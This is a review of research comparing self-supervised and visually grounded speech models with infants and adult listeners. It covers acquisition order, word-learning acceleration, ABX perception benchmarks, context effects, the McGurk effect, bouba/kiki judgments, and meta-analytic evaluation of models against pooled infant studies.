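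An earlier study by Räsänen and Khorrami made the opposite compromise, using about three and a half hours of speech from infants' head cameras but replacing the images with people's labels for what the infant was attending to. The model showed early signs of learning words and speech sounds. Räsänen notes that no one has yet combined real sound and real images from children's lives on a realistic scale.

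### Sounds before words, and words before meanings

A classical account is that infants learn the sounds of their language first and then the words built from them. An alternative is that they try to make sense of speech from the start and learn the sounds along the way.

Khorrami, Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2023), in *Computational Insights to Acquisition of Phonemes, Words, and Word Meanings*, compared these possibilities with a model that could learn by predicting sound and by matching speech with pictures. Some versions started with sound alone and added pictures later. Others used both methods throughout, with equal weight or with more weight on the pictures. The researchers tested sound discrimination with ABX. To test word forms, they used 89 words from a checklist of early vocabulary and measured whether different recordings of a word such as "dog" were close to each other and far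 from other words such as "doll".

Räsänen reports that the models always learned in the same order: first to discriminate sounds, then word forms, and finally the links between words and objects. This held even when training concentrated on matching speech with pictures. Models trained on sound alone learned the first two but never learned what words refer to. Adding pictures after a period of sound-only training made word learning much faster, and when the pictures were later removed, the models mostly kept the meanings they had learned.

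A child-like order of acquisition doesn't reveal the learning goal. To match "dog" with the right picture, a network has to distinguish it from "doll", and so has to distinguish some sounds. Sound discrimination can come first because matching words to pictures depends on it. If infants show the same order, they may be learning sounds for their own sake or as a by-product of trying to understand speech.

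The tests may also favour this order. Poli and colleagues' untrained networks already discriminated sounds better than chance, but an untrained network can match the word "dog" to dogs only by chance. An ability that starts above chance will tend to appear first under almost any kind of training.

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of abilities in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch speech. Every 1,000 training steps, up to step 100,000, they measured nine kinds of information in the models' representations, ranging from acoustic detail to phonemes, syllables, words and the grammatical structure of sentences. For comparison, they took the same measurements on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sounds.

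Two of the models were wav2vec 2.0 models, and the other four came from HuBERT's usual two rounds of training. In the first round, HuBERT learns to predict groups derived from simple acoustic measurements. In the second, a new network learns to predict groups derived from the first network's internal representations.

In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic information levelled off first, followed by phonemes, syllables and words fairly close together, and then grammar. Most phoneme and word scores overtook those of the model trained on other sounds after about 10,000 steps, but sentence-structure scores took about 50,000. In second-round HuBERT, the different kinds of information developed more nearly in parallel. The training target can therefore affect the timing, even though changing the balance between sound and pictures did not change the order in Khorrami and colleagues' models.

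The stages overlapped even in the first group of models. Most scores began to rise at the start of training, and the stages are ordered by when each score neared its maximum. Some measures of word meaning neared their maximum before the measure of word form did, though de Heer Kloots and colleagues caution that these meaning measures may partly reflect pronunciation. Grammar may have come last because it depends on knowing words, or only because it requires information from a longer stretch of speech. The researchers suggest testing this directly by suppressing information about word forms during training and seeing whether grammar still emerges.

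### Whether children get better at learning words

Models may learn words in the same order as children but at a very different pace. Children say few words at first and then add them faster and faster. This alone doesn't show that they are getting better at learning. Even if a child gets closer to learning a word by the same amount each time they hear it, they may finish learning many words at around the same time.

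Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested whether the drops get bigger. The data came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. They covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three checklists per child. Frank fitted a model that gives each word a difficulty and each child an ability:

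chance of saying the word = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[difficulty − ability])

ability = child's efficiency + κ × ln(age ÷ 18 months) + a constant

If κ (kappa) is 1, every month of listening counts the same, and if it is higher, later months count for more. For the chance of saying a word to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds have to grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. With a κ of 1, the child's age would also have to grow 81-fold, but with a κ of 11 it only has to grow by about half, for example from 16 to 24 months. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children were between 10.6 and 13.3.

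Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversations with children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. For 609 words from the checklists, Frank measured each model's surprise at the word in about 50 passages that had not been part of its training. Surprise falls as a model learns, and Frank timed the learning of each word by fitting an S-shaped curve:

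surprise = lowest + (highest − lowest) ÷ (1 + exp[(x − m) ÷ s])

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of training data, m is the value of x at which half of the fall has happened, and s is larger when the fall is more gradual. The equivalent of κ is 1 ÷ (s × ln 10).

Frank fitted these curves to results collected during training on the full 24 million words, and to results from separate models trained on 0.5 to 24 million words. Both gave values of κ around 1. The models' average surprisal on the checklist words showed the same steady returns. By Frank's fitted formula, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the surprisal that more training could still remove, regardless of how much text the model had already received.

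Frank offers two main explanations for the children's acceleration. Memory and processing speed improve greatly in the first three years, so an older child gets more out of each sentence. Children also use what they know to learn more, for instance by guessing that an unfamiliar word refers to the one object whose name they don't know. But in earlier simulations, letting known words make new ones easier to learn changed the timing of vocabulary growth without creating acceleration by itself. Simpler speech to younger children is probably not the cause, because parents don't typically adjust their speech so finely, and models don't learn better when they receive simple material first. Large language models can learn new words from a few examples in a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability usually emerges only after training on far more language than a child hears.

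The children's curves are clearly steeper than the models', but this doesn't have to mean that children's learning speeds up. Suppose a child says a word after hearing it 100 times, and the hearings come at random. The chance that the child says the word would rise from 10 to 90 per cent as the expected number of hearings goes from about 87 to 113. The curve would be very steep even though every hearing counts the same. A model's surprisal has no such threshold and can fall a little with every example. A fairer comparison might count a word as learned once the model's surprisal falls below a fixed level.

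Frank's estimates of how often children hear a word before they say it are more direct evidence that word learning accelerates. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. Within each word class, such as nouns or verbs, the number of hearings drops steeply as the age of learning rises. But words learned later also tend to be rarer, and a child can learn a rare word by the age of three only if the word takes few hearings to learn. Frank accepts that the evidence for acceleration comes from how well the model fits the data rather than from an experiment. The checklists also record what children say, which depends partly on how well they can speak, so direct tests of comprehension would help to separate word knowledge from speaking ability.

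## Adult listening experiments: confusions, context effects and audiovisual illusions

Most experiments on infants give one average for a whole group, but adults can answer a question after every recording, hundreds of times in a session. Researchers can therefore check whether a model has trouble with the same recordings as people. This test is stricter than comparing overall scores, because two listeners who are both right 80 per cent of the time may make different mistakes.

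### Giving people the ABX test

Millet and Dunbar (2020), in *Perceptimatic*, gave people the ABX test that researchers normally use on models. They cut 5,202 sets of three short extracts, called A, B and X, from French and English audiobooks. Each extract contains three speech sounds, as in "sake" and "soak". A and B differ only in the middle sound, and X comes from a different speaker and matches either A or B. The listeners, 91 Americans and 93 French people, each judged 190 sets.

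To predict what people will do, Millet and Dunbar use how much closer X is to the right answer, which the usual ABX score ignores:

δ = d(wrong answer, X) − d(right answer, X)

The larger δ is, the easier the set should be for a listener. A statistical model called a probit regression turns δ into a prediction:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a + b × δ)

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the program chooses the a and b that best fit the listeners' answers. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, for example, a set with a δ of 0.1 gives a 76 per cent chance of a correct answer, and a set with a δ of 0.5 gives 93 per cent.

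The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the answers listeners chose. A mistake on the harder set adds ln(0.24) ≈ −1.4, while a mistake on the easier one adds ln(0.07) ≈ −2.7. A model therefore fits well if people's mistakes fall mostly on the sets where its δ is small, regardless of its own accuracy.

### More accurate than people but less like them

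Millet and Dunbar (2020), in *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models*, compared the American listeners with several models. One was DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser trained on English recordings with written transcripts. Another was a clustering model of the kind Schatz and colleagues used for "r" and "l". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | English extracts | French extracts |
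|---|---|---|
| American listeners | 79.5 | 76.7 |
| DeepSpeech | 89.5 | 80.2 |
| Clustering model, trained on English | 88.3 | 82.0 |
| Network trained with labels on 17 other languages | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Raw acoustic measurements | 78.6 | 78.3 |

DeepSpeech was 10 points more accurate than the listeners on English, but it predicted their answers poorly. Its log-likelihood was 249 lower than the clustering model's and 45 lower than the raw measurements'. It was also too specialised for English, as its accuracy was about 9 points lower on French than on English, compared with a drop of less than 3 points for the American listeners.

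The *Perceptimatic* study found something similar with models from a 2017 competition for learning speech sounds without labels. More accurate models generally predicted listeners better. The clear exception was the competition's reference recogniser, which had learned from transcripts. It was right on about 92 per cent of the sets in each language but was unexpectedly bad at predicting listeners. Another entry extended the clustering model to make it less sensitive to who was speaking, which raised its accuracy by about 2 points but made it less like listeners.

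Millet and Dunbar suggest that human listening may not be tuned to identifying the sounds of the native language as accurately as possible. Alternatively, the extracts may be too unnatural. The Americans got one in five of the English sets wrong, though they presumably understand English audiobooks without difficulty. Hearing only three sounds from the middle of a sentence may make people judge by general acoustic resemblance, which they would rarely do in conversation.

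Later work showed that the result depends on the recogniser. In *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, Millet and Dunbar (2022) trained DeepSpeech to transcribe phonemes instead of ordinary spelling, and it became one of the best predictors of human answers. This change seems to have been critical. English often spells the same sound with different letters, so a network trained on spelling may learn distinctions that listeners have no reason to make. High accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less humanlike, but it is poor evidence that the model matches human perception.

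### Differences between French and English listeners

The 2022 study mainly tested whether self-supervised models acquire the perceptual biases of a particular language, such as English speakers' trouble hearing the difference between the French words "rue" (street) and "roue" (wheel). The researchers combined five experiments, with 259 French-speaking and 280 English-speaking participants and 662 contrasts from six languages. They trained contrastive predictive coding, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 600-hour collections of French or English speech. For comparison, they also trained each type of model on about 600 hours of music, animal sounds and other recordings without human voices.

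Models trained on speech predicted people's responses better than those trained on other sounds. On individual recordings, they did about as well as the phoneme recogniser. But when the researchers averaged over all the recordings of a contrast, the self-supervised models predicted responses less well than raw acoustic measurements. The self-supervised models seem to capture what makes a particular recording unclear, but not which pairs of sounds people consistently find hard.

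To measure the effect of native language, Millet and Dunbar subtracted the English listeners' accuracy on each contrast from the French listeners' accuracy. They did the same with the average δ of the English-trained and French-trained models, after putting both on the same scale. Suppose French listeners are right on the contrast between "rue" and "roue" 90 per cent of the time and English listeners 70 per cent, a difference of 20 points. If the French-trained model has an average δ of 1.2 and the English-trained model 0.8, the models differ by 0.4, in the same direction as the listeners. The score is the correlation between the listener differences and the model differences over all the contrasts.

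Contrastive predictive coding showed a small effect of this kind. It matched the phoneme recogniser over the whole dataset but did much worse on vowels chosen to separate the two groups of listeners. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT showed almost no effect. Millet and Dunbar say these two models learned a universal space for speech sounds, which would also explain why engineers can use a model trained on one language for another.

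Millet, Chitoran and Dunbar (2022), in *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model*, tested an older explanation of listeners' biases, that people hear a foreign sound as one or more of their own phonemes. They asked one group of French and English speakers to label 61 vowels from six languages with the closest vowel of their own. Other participants took an ABX test on 79 pairs of these vowels, with added noise to make it harder. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much the labels overlap:

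overlap = sum, over all native vowels, of the smaller of the two shares

In a hypothetical example, 70 per cent of English speakers label the vowel of "rue" as the vowel of "boot", 20 per cent as that of "book" and 10 per cent as that of "beat". For "roue", 90 per cent choose "boot" and 10 per cent "book". The overlap is the sum of the smaller proportion for each label, 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, so English speakers should find the pair difficult to tell apart. French has both vowels, so French speakers would label them differently and their overlap would be close to 0.

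The differences in overlap between French and English speakers had a correlation of 0.66 with the differences in their ABX accuracy. The correlation was 0.05 for the clustering model and for versions of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on transcribed French or English. The comparison favours the overlap score, which comes from people who share the listeners' native language, while the models had only recordings and transcripts. Still, the results show that the listeners' biases are regular enough to predict and that these models lack most of them.

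Assimilation to native phonemes didn't fully explain the results either, because adding the δ of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to the overlap score significantly improved the predictions for both groups. Millet and colleagues conclude that people use both phoneme categories and finer acoustic detail. This finding in adults doesn't settle whether infants have categories.

The averages may also have hidden some effects of the training language. Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, compared an English wav2vec 2.0 with a version that had continued training on 4,200 hours of Hindi. A simple classifier identified Hindi sounds with 10 per cent higher accuracy from the Hindi model's representations than from the English model's, and English sounds with 3 per cent higher accuracy from the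 English model's. So wav2vec 2.0 learns something specific to its training language.

However, the differences between the English and Hindi models did not match the difficulties English speakers have. English speakers struggle most with the two Hindi "t" sounds that Werker and Tees used with infants, and find it much easier to hear whether a consonant has a puff of air after it. The English model separated the two "t" sounds about as well as the Hindi model did, and the largest gap between the models, 25 per cent, was on the puff of air.

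The classifier learned from labelled Hindi examples, so this shows only that the English model keeps the information needed to separate the two "t" sounds. English listeners' ears may keep it too, without their knowing which part of the sound to attend to. An ABX test on the same sounds would be closer to what people do in experiments.

### A sound between "l" and "r"

People's perception of a sound also depends on what comes before it. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". Dominic Massaro and Michael Cohen played listeners sounds between "l" and "r" after different consonants. People tended to hear an ambiguous sound as "r" after "t" and as "l" after "s", the combinations English allows.

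de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated this with wav2vec 2.0. They used a speech synthesiser to make the invented syllables "lih" and "rih", then blended one into the other in 11 steps. They made further versions with "t", "s" or "v" in front, in a male and a female voice. "V" served as a comparison, since neither "vl" nor "vr" is usual in English.

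They needed a measure that also works for a model that doesn't produce letters. They took the model's representation of the ambiguous sound X and compared it with the representations of the clear "l" and "r" at the ends of the series:

similarity to "r" = 1 − d(X, "r") ÷ [d(X, "r") + d(X, "l")]

If X is 0.2 from "r" and 0.3 from "l", its similarity to "r" is 1 − 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a preference for "r".

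A version of the model fine-tuned to transcribe English switched from "l" to "r" at about the middle of the series when no consonant came before the sound, at step 4 after "t", and only at step 6 after "s". The preceding consonant had the largest effect on the most ambiguous sounds, as it generally does in people.

wav2vec 2.0 first encodes slices of 25 milliseconds separately, then passes them through 12 layers that combine information from the whole recording. There was no effect of the preceding consonant in the first of these layers. It appeared around the fourth and lasted to the end. A model that had only learned to fill gaps in English speech, without transcripts, showed a weaker effect that began at about the same depth. An untrained network showed no clear effect, and neither did the model that Millet and Dunbar had trained on sounds other than speech.

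The bias must therefore come from training on speech. Whether it comes from the rules of English is less certain, because the study did not include a model trained on another language. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, note that even nonhuman animals show some effects of neighbouring sounds, and that researchers have long debated how far general hearing can explain these effects. A useful control would be a model trained on Polish, which allows "tl" and "sr" at the start of words, as in "tlen" (oxygen) and "sroka" (magpie). If that model showed the same shift after "t" and "s", knowledge of English combinations could not be the explanation. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also say that their experiment is too small to support general conclusions about such models.

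### Mandarin tones after other tones

Kirby and colleagues looked for a different effect of context, in which listeners correct for the way one sound distorts the next. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable helps determine which word it is. Tone 4 falls from a high pitch, and tone 3 is low and falls only slightly. But after a syllable that ends high, tone 3 also starts high and resembles tone 4. Listeners compensated for this in an earlier experiment. They heard ambiguous syllables as tone 3 rather than tone 4 more often after a tone that ended high than after one that ended low. When they heard the syllables alone, their answers were in between.

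The researchers used syllables from forty speakers to make series that changed from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps. Combining these with the different contexts gave about 192,000 recordings. They tested a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, and a version fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts. For both, they used the similarity measure from the "l" and "r" study.

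The model trained without transcripts showed no compensation in any layer. In the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables shifted slightly towards tone 3 after tone 1, which is high throughout. But tone 2, which also ends high, had about the same effect as tone 4, which ends low, whereas these two tones have opposite effects on people.

Kirby and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the tone from the models' representations. The classifiers showed some compensation, and the pattern in the eighth layer of the fine-tuned model looked quite similar to the human one. On syllables without context, however, they did not produce the normal switch from one tone to the other. With the fine-tuned model, they mostly chose tone 4 regardless of pitch. The classifiers were trained on syllables within whole sentences, so isolated syllables may have been too unfamiliar.

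The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a model can learn human-like context effects without transcripts. A model can learn that "tl" is rare in English by counting which sounds occur together, but to compensate for the previous tone, it has to work out how much that tone affected a syllable's pitch. Pitch also varies with the speaker, the sentence and the neighbouring consonants, as Kirby and colleagues note, so the previous tone is only one of many possible causes.

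The similarity measure could also have missed some compensation because it compares each step with the two ends of the same series in the same context. If a preceding tone moved the representations of all 14 steps, including the ends, by the same amount, the measure would hardly change. People have no such moving reference, since they only answer "tone 3" or "tone 4". The finding is good evidence against a shift specific to ambiguous syllables, but weaker evidence that context had no useful effect.

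### Hearing a word a piece at a time

In the gating method, which François Grosjean introduced in 1980, people hear the first fraction of a word, then progressively longer ones, and guess the word each time. They often recognize it before hearing all of it. According to the cohort model, an influential explanation of this result, the first sounds of a word bring to mind all the words that start that way, and later sounds rule them out until one is left. In other theories, the beginning matters less and candidate words suppress one another.

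In *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech*, Havard, Chevrot and Besacier (2019) used gating on a network trained to match spoken captions with photographs. They played it the names of 80 kinds of object and counted how many of its ten top-ranked pictures showed that object. Although it had been trained only on whole captions, the network got at least eight of the ten pictures right for half of the words. It did better on words that were frequent in the captions, but word length made no difference.

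The researchers then removed sound from the words. As they cut more from the end, the network still found the right pictures at first, then gradually got worse. It got worse quickly when they cut from the beginning. With only the first consonant and vowel of "giraffe", all ten pictures it found were correct. Without the first consonant, none were, even though the rest of the word is longer than that consonant and vowel.

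The network had learned some parts of phrases as words. When the researchers removed more and more of "baseball bat" from the beginning, the share of correct pictures fell to zero, then rose to about 90 per cent when only "bat" was left. The network had evidently connected both "baseball bat" and "bat" with the same object. The results for "giraffe" could mean that it had learned either the whole word or only the beginning.

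The network does resemble the cohort model in the importance of word beginnings, but this may follow from how it processes sound. It receives speech in order, so every time "giraffe" occurs in training, the network processes the beginning before it receives the rest, and it never receives the end without the beginning. A network that processed the whole word at once would be a good comparison.

Havard and colleagues suggest that words might compete in the network, and later studies tested this more directly. Scholten, Merkx and Scharenborg (2020), in *Learning to Recognise Words using Visually Grounded Speech*, found that a similar model recognised a word less well if many other words began the same way. Merkx and Scholten (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, found that recognition was affected by both the number of words that begin the same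 way and the number that sound similar overall. Both also affect word recognition in people. A version of the model limited to a fixed set of internal codes needed to hear more of a word before recognising it.

These results fit the idea that the network keeps several candidate words at once as it processes speech, as the cohort model describes. But gating alone can't show this, because a list of the best-matching pictures doesn't indicate how many words are still candidates.

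### Hearing "ba" while seeing "ga"

In the McGurk effect, which Harry McGurk and John MacDonald described in 1976, many people who hear "ba" while watching a face say "ga" perceive "da". Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested whether this happens in AV-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that learns from speech and video of the speaker's lips. The model received 25 clips with mismatched sound and lips. Forty-four Spanish-speaking adults each saw one clip, so that they could not get used to the illusion. The table shows the answers as percentages.

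| Answer | People | AV-HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "da", the illusion | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| "ba", the sound | 31.8 | 32.0 |
| "ga", the lips | 13.6 | 0 |
| "pa" | 6.8 | 0 |

When the sound and lips were both "ba", the model answered "ba" for 24 of 25 clips. The mismatch between sound and lips therefore caused most of its "da" answers, so the model shows something like the McGurk effect.

The nearly identical shares of "ba" come from samples too small to support Portillo López's view that they are a major finding and suggest the model has captured how strongly people rely on sound. The model gave "ba" for 8 of 25 clips, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 17 and 52 per cent, and the human figure is almost as uncertain. The 20-point difference in "da" answers is also not statistically significant by an ordinary comparison of two proportions (p ≈ 0.1), although Portillo López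 describes the model as fusing sound and lips significantly more often than people.

The model's lack of "ga" and "pa" answers is harder to attribute to chance. Nine of the 44 people gave one of these answers. If the model did so at the same rate, it would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of giving neither in 25 clips. Portillo López concludes that the model lacks the natural variability, or "neural noise", of human perception.

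But the experiment compares 44 people with a single model. Earlier research found that some people experience the illusion far more often than others, so much of the variety in human answers may come from differences between people. One person who saw all 25 clips might be as consistent as AV-HuBERT. The researcher also counted only the model's most probable answer to each clip, which hides any uncertainty. The model gave "ga" an average probability of 8 per cent, so sampling answers according to their probabilities would sometimes have produced "ga". A fairer test would show every clip to every person and train several copies of the model from different starting points.

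### Round sounds and pointed sounds

When people hear the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" and see a round shape and a pointed one, most match "bouba" with the round shape. This holds in many languages, though the effect is stronger in some than in others. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, tested eight speech language models, which are large models that accept recorded speech as well as text and answer in words. These models are much closer to commercial AI systems than the small networks used in most of these experiments.

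Their most informative test used 536 invented words that people had already rated. The models rated each recording from 1 to 7 for how rounded it sounded, and separately for how pointed. The researchers combined the ratings:

roundness = [rounded + (8 − pointed)] ÷ 2

A word rated 6 for rounded and 3 for pointed gets a score of (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5, because the pointed rating is reversed from 3 to 5. Scores from the best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with people's scores. Ratings by different groups of people agree well enough that a perfect model could reach about 0.84. Three of the eight models showed no significant correlation with people's scores.

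The models also seemed to use different features of the sound than people do. People's judgments depend most on spectral tilt, which is how steeply a sound's energy falls from low to high frequencies. The correlation between how much words differed in tilt and how much their ratings differed was 0.43 for people and at most 0.06 for the models.

In another test, four models that also accept images had to match the recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" with shapes. The table shows the percentage of expected matches, averaged over ten languages.

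| | "Bouba" with the round shape | "Kiki" with the pointed shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 67 | 64 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 18 | 77 |

MiniCPM-o's results look fairly human here, but it picked the first shape 70 per cent of the time. Gemma always picked the first shape. Each shape came first in half of the trials. Without this balancing, Gemma could have appeared to match every sound correctly or none. Qwen3-Omni mostly chose the pointed shape regardless of the sound.

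Gemini's perfect score is also unlike people's results, because people disagree about "kiki" fairly often. Gemini's ratings of the 536 words correlated at only 0.39 with people's, so Tsai and colleagues think it may have memorised which shape goes with each of the two famous words. They could test this by having it match the shapes with less familiar words from the larger set.

All four models' ratings of pictures of shapes correlated closely with people's (0.94 to 0.97). Tsai and colleagues infer that the weakness lies in how the models represent speech. That is plausible, but the experiments measured only the models' answers. A model might represent spectral tilt well and still fail to connect it with the word "rounded". Training a classifier to read the tilt from the models' internal layers would help show whether they fail to represent the sound or fail to use it.

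## Comparing models with pooled infant studies across age

Researchers usually compare a model of an infant with the average result from one small group of infants at one or two ages. If that average is wrong, even a perfect model will fail to match it. Some researchers therefore compare models with the pooled results of many infant studies, and with how those results change with age.

### Why one infant study is a weak target

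Pooling requires a common scale, because one laboratory may count sucks per minute while another measures seconds of looking. The usual scale is the effect size, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the scores:

effect size d = (mean of condition 1 − mean of condition 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Suppose infants listen to speech addressed to babies for an average of 9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3, and to speech addressed to adults for 8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. The pooled standard deviation is √[(3² + 2²) ÷ 2] ≈ 2.55 seconds, so

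d = (9 − 8) ÷ 2.55 ≈ 0.39

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of all the studies on a question, giving more weight to the larger ones. Bergmann, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting Replicability in Developmental Research Through Meta-analyses*, examined 12 meta-analyses of early language development. The median effect size was 0.45, and a typical study had 18 participants. Median statistical power, the chance that a study of typical size would detect the effect, was 44 per cent, although researchers usually aim for at least 80. Power was 37 per cent for telling native vowels apart and 8 per cent for finding words in speech. The researchers calculated power as if each study had tested different infants in its two conditions. Studies that test the same infants in both usually have somewhat more power.

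Studies with low power miss real effects and overestimate the ones they find. If the true effect is 0.45 and each of two groups has 18 infants, the measured effect has to reach about 0.68 to be statistically significant. Every study that finds a significant effect in the right direction will therefore overestimate it by at least half. Since journals tend to prefer significant results, a researcher who uses the effect from a famous study as the target for a model will probably set the target too high.

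Low power is even more of a problem for questions about age. If an ability is equally strong in younger and older infants, and the study at each age has a power of 44 per cent, the older infants will succeed and the younger ones fail by chance about 25 per cent of the time (0.56 × 0.44). This can make the ability seem to appear between the two ages.

In 1994, Peter Jusczyk and colleagues found that infants preferred syllables with common English sound patterns at nine months but not at six, and this became the accepted timetable. *Infants' developing sensitivity to native language phonotactics*, by Sundara, Zhou and colleagues, later pooled 84 experiments with 1,924 infants and found an average effect of 0.38. Infants were sensitive to vowel harmony, which requires the vowels in a word to resemble each other, before eight months, while their sensitivity to consonant patterns was consistent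 between eight and ten months. A model could therefore seem to learn too early or too late depending on which pattern researchers chose.

Running the same experiment in many laboratories also gives a better target. In the first ManyBabies project, 67 laboratories tested whether infants prefer speech addressed to babies over speech addressed to adults. *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (2020) reports an effect of 0.35, about half the average of 0.67 in earlier studies. The average across published studies has since fallen too, to 0.47 in the updated collection used in *A synthesis of early cognitive and language development using (meta-)meta-analysis* (Cao, Lewis and Frank, 2023) and about 0.35 in another. But pooling published studies doesn't always correct exaggerated effects. The same synthesis gives an average effect of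 0.22 for learning abstract patterns such as ABA, for which *ManyBabies 3* found strong evidence of no effect.

### How MetaEval compares two curves

Cruz Blandón, Cristia and Räsänen (2023), in *Introducing Meta-analysis in the Evaluation of Computational Models of Infant Language Development*, proposed using meta-analyses as the standard for models. Their method, MetaEval, has four steps:

1. Researchers fit a curve to the pooled infant effect sizes, with age as a predictor. This gives an expected effect at each age, with a confidence interval around it.
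2. They train a model on speech and save copies along the way. The amount of speech a copy has received determines its simulated age.
3. They give each copy a version of the infants' test and calculate an effect size from its responses.
4. They compare the two curves. A copy is compatible with infants of its age if its effect size is at least as large as the lower end of the infants' confidence interval.

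There is no upper limit, because tiredness and wriggling add random variation to infants' scores, so the effect size underestimates their ability. In the example above, if half the variance were noise, removing it would reduce the standard deviation from 2.55 to 1.80 seconds and raise the effect size from 0.39 to 0.55.

The discrimination test resembles ABX. Preference is harder to test because a model has no listening time to measure. MetaEval uses the model's prediction error instead, on the assumption that infants pay more attention to speech they find harder to predict. This assumption has some support, since the melody of speech to babies is less predictable than that of speech to adults.

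Räsänen adds that MetaEval encourages researchers to test several abilities in the same model without changing its settings between tests. A model adjusted to reproduce one infant result will often fail on the others.

The 2023 paper applied the method to infants' preference for speech addressed to babies and to their discrimination of native and foreign vowels. The models were autoregressive predictive coding, which predicts the sound itself, and contrastive predictive coding. *Simulating prenatal language exposure in computational models* (Cruz Blandón, Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models struggled to reproduce how infants' abilities change with age.

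### How uncertain the infant curve is

It's not always clear what change the models should reproduce. Cao and colleagues fitted four curves to each of 23 meta-analyses: no change with age, a straight line, a curve that flattens out and a curve with a bend. They scored each curve on how well it fitted, with a penalty for complexity. If two scores differ by less than 4, there is very little evidence for either curve over the other. The table shows some of their results.

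| Ability | Average effect size (95 per cent interval) | Power of a typical study (per cent) | How much worse "no change" scored than the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling native vowels apart | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.75) | 49 | 0 |
| Telling foreign vowels apart | 0.65 (0.20 to 1.10) | 68 | 0 |
| Preferring speech addressed to babies | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 25 | 0 |
| Finding words in speech | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 17 | 0 |
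| Learning abstract patterns | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 12 | 0.4 |
| Matching a new word to the object without a known name | 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56) | 99 | 37.2 |
| Following another person's gaze | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.01) | 93 | 43.7 |

Infants' ability to follow gaze and match new words to objects clearly changes with age. For most of the 23 abilities, no curve fit the data meaningfully better than the others. The most surprising result is for foreign vowels. A decline in infants' ability to tell them apart is one of the best-known findings about infants, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sho Tsuji and Alejandrina Cristia found one, but in the newer analysis a flat line fits the data slightly better than a sloping one. The decline may still be real, but these pooled data are a poor basis for faulting a model that doesn't show it.

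Cao, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating age-related change in infants' linguistic and cognitive development using (meta-)meta-analysis*, extended the work to 25 phenomena and found that most effects did not change meaningfully with age. They tested four explanations:

- Selection may be stricter for studies of younger infants, which would make the youngest look too able.
- Researchers may adapt their methods for older infants, for example by giving them harder tests.
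- The ability may grow only under some of the conditions tested.
- Growth may start only after infancy.

None of these explained the flat curves in most of the datasets.

Infants' language abilities very likely change as they go from babbling to talking. Pooled studies may miss this change partly because effect sizes from different laboratories are hard to compare. For native vowels, the 2023 synthesis found that effects were 0.96 larger in studies using the sucking method than in studies of looking, and 0.58 larger in head-turn studies. In eight of the 23 meta-analyses, studies by the most prolific author or team in the area found larger effects than the rest. Differences like these could easily hide a modest change with age.

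Pooling children's responses may show growth more clearly than pooling effect sizes. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (2026) combined many datasets on how children recognise familiar words and found that their speed, accuracy and consistency all improve with age. The 2023 synthesis had only 14 effect sizes for this ability, and its evidence for any change with age was too weak to support a conclusion.

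### Simulating hearing before birth

Models might also fit infants badly because they simulate a newborn who has never heard speech. Fetuses respond to sound well before birth, though the womb lets through mostly low frequencies. According to one version of the prosodic bootstrapping hypothesis, fetuses learn about the melody and rhythm of speech, which helps them learn language later.

Infants born early get less of this experience. In 2021, Nayeli Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues compared English-learning infants born at term with infants born about ten weeks early. They tested whether the infants could tell apart two Cantonese tones that English doesn't use. The full-term infants lost this ability after nine months, but the preterm infants still had it at about ten and a half months. Both groups started to prefer syllables with common English sound patterns at ten and a half months. These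 results fit the hypothesis, because a fetus can hear pitch, which distinguishes tones, but infants have to learn about consonants after birth.

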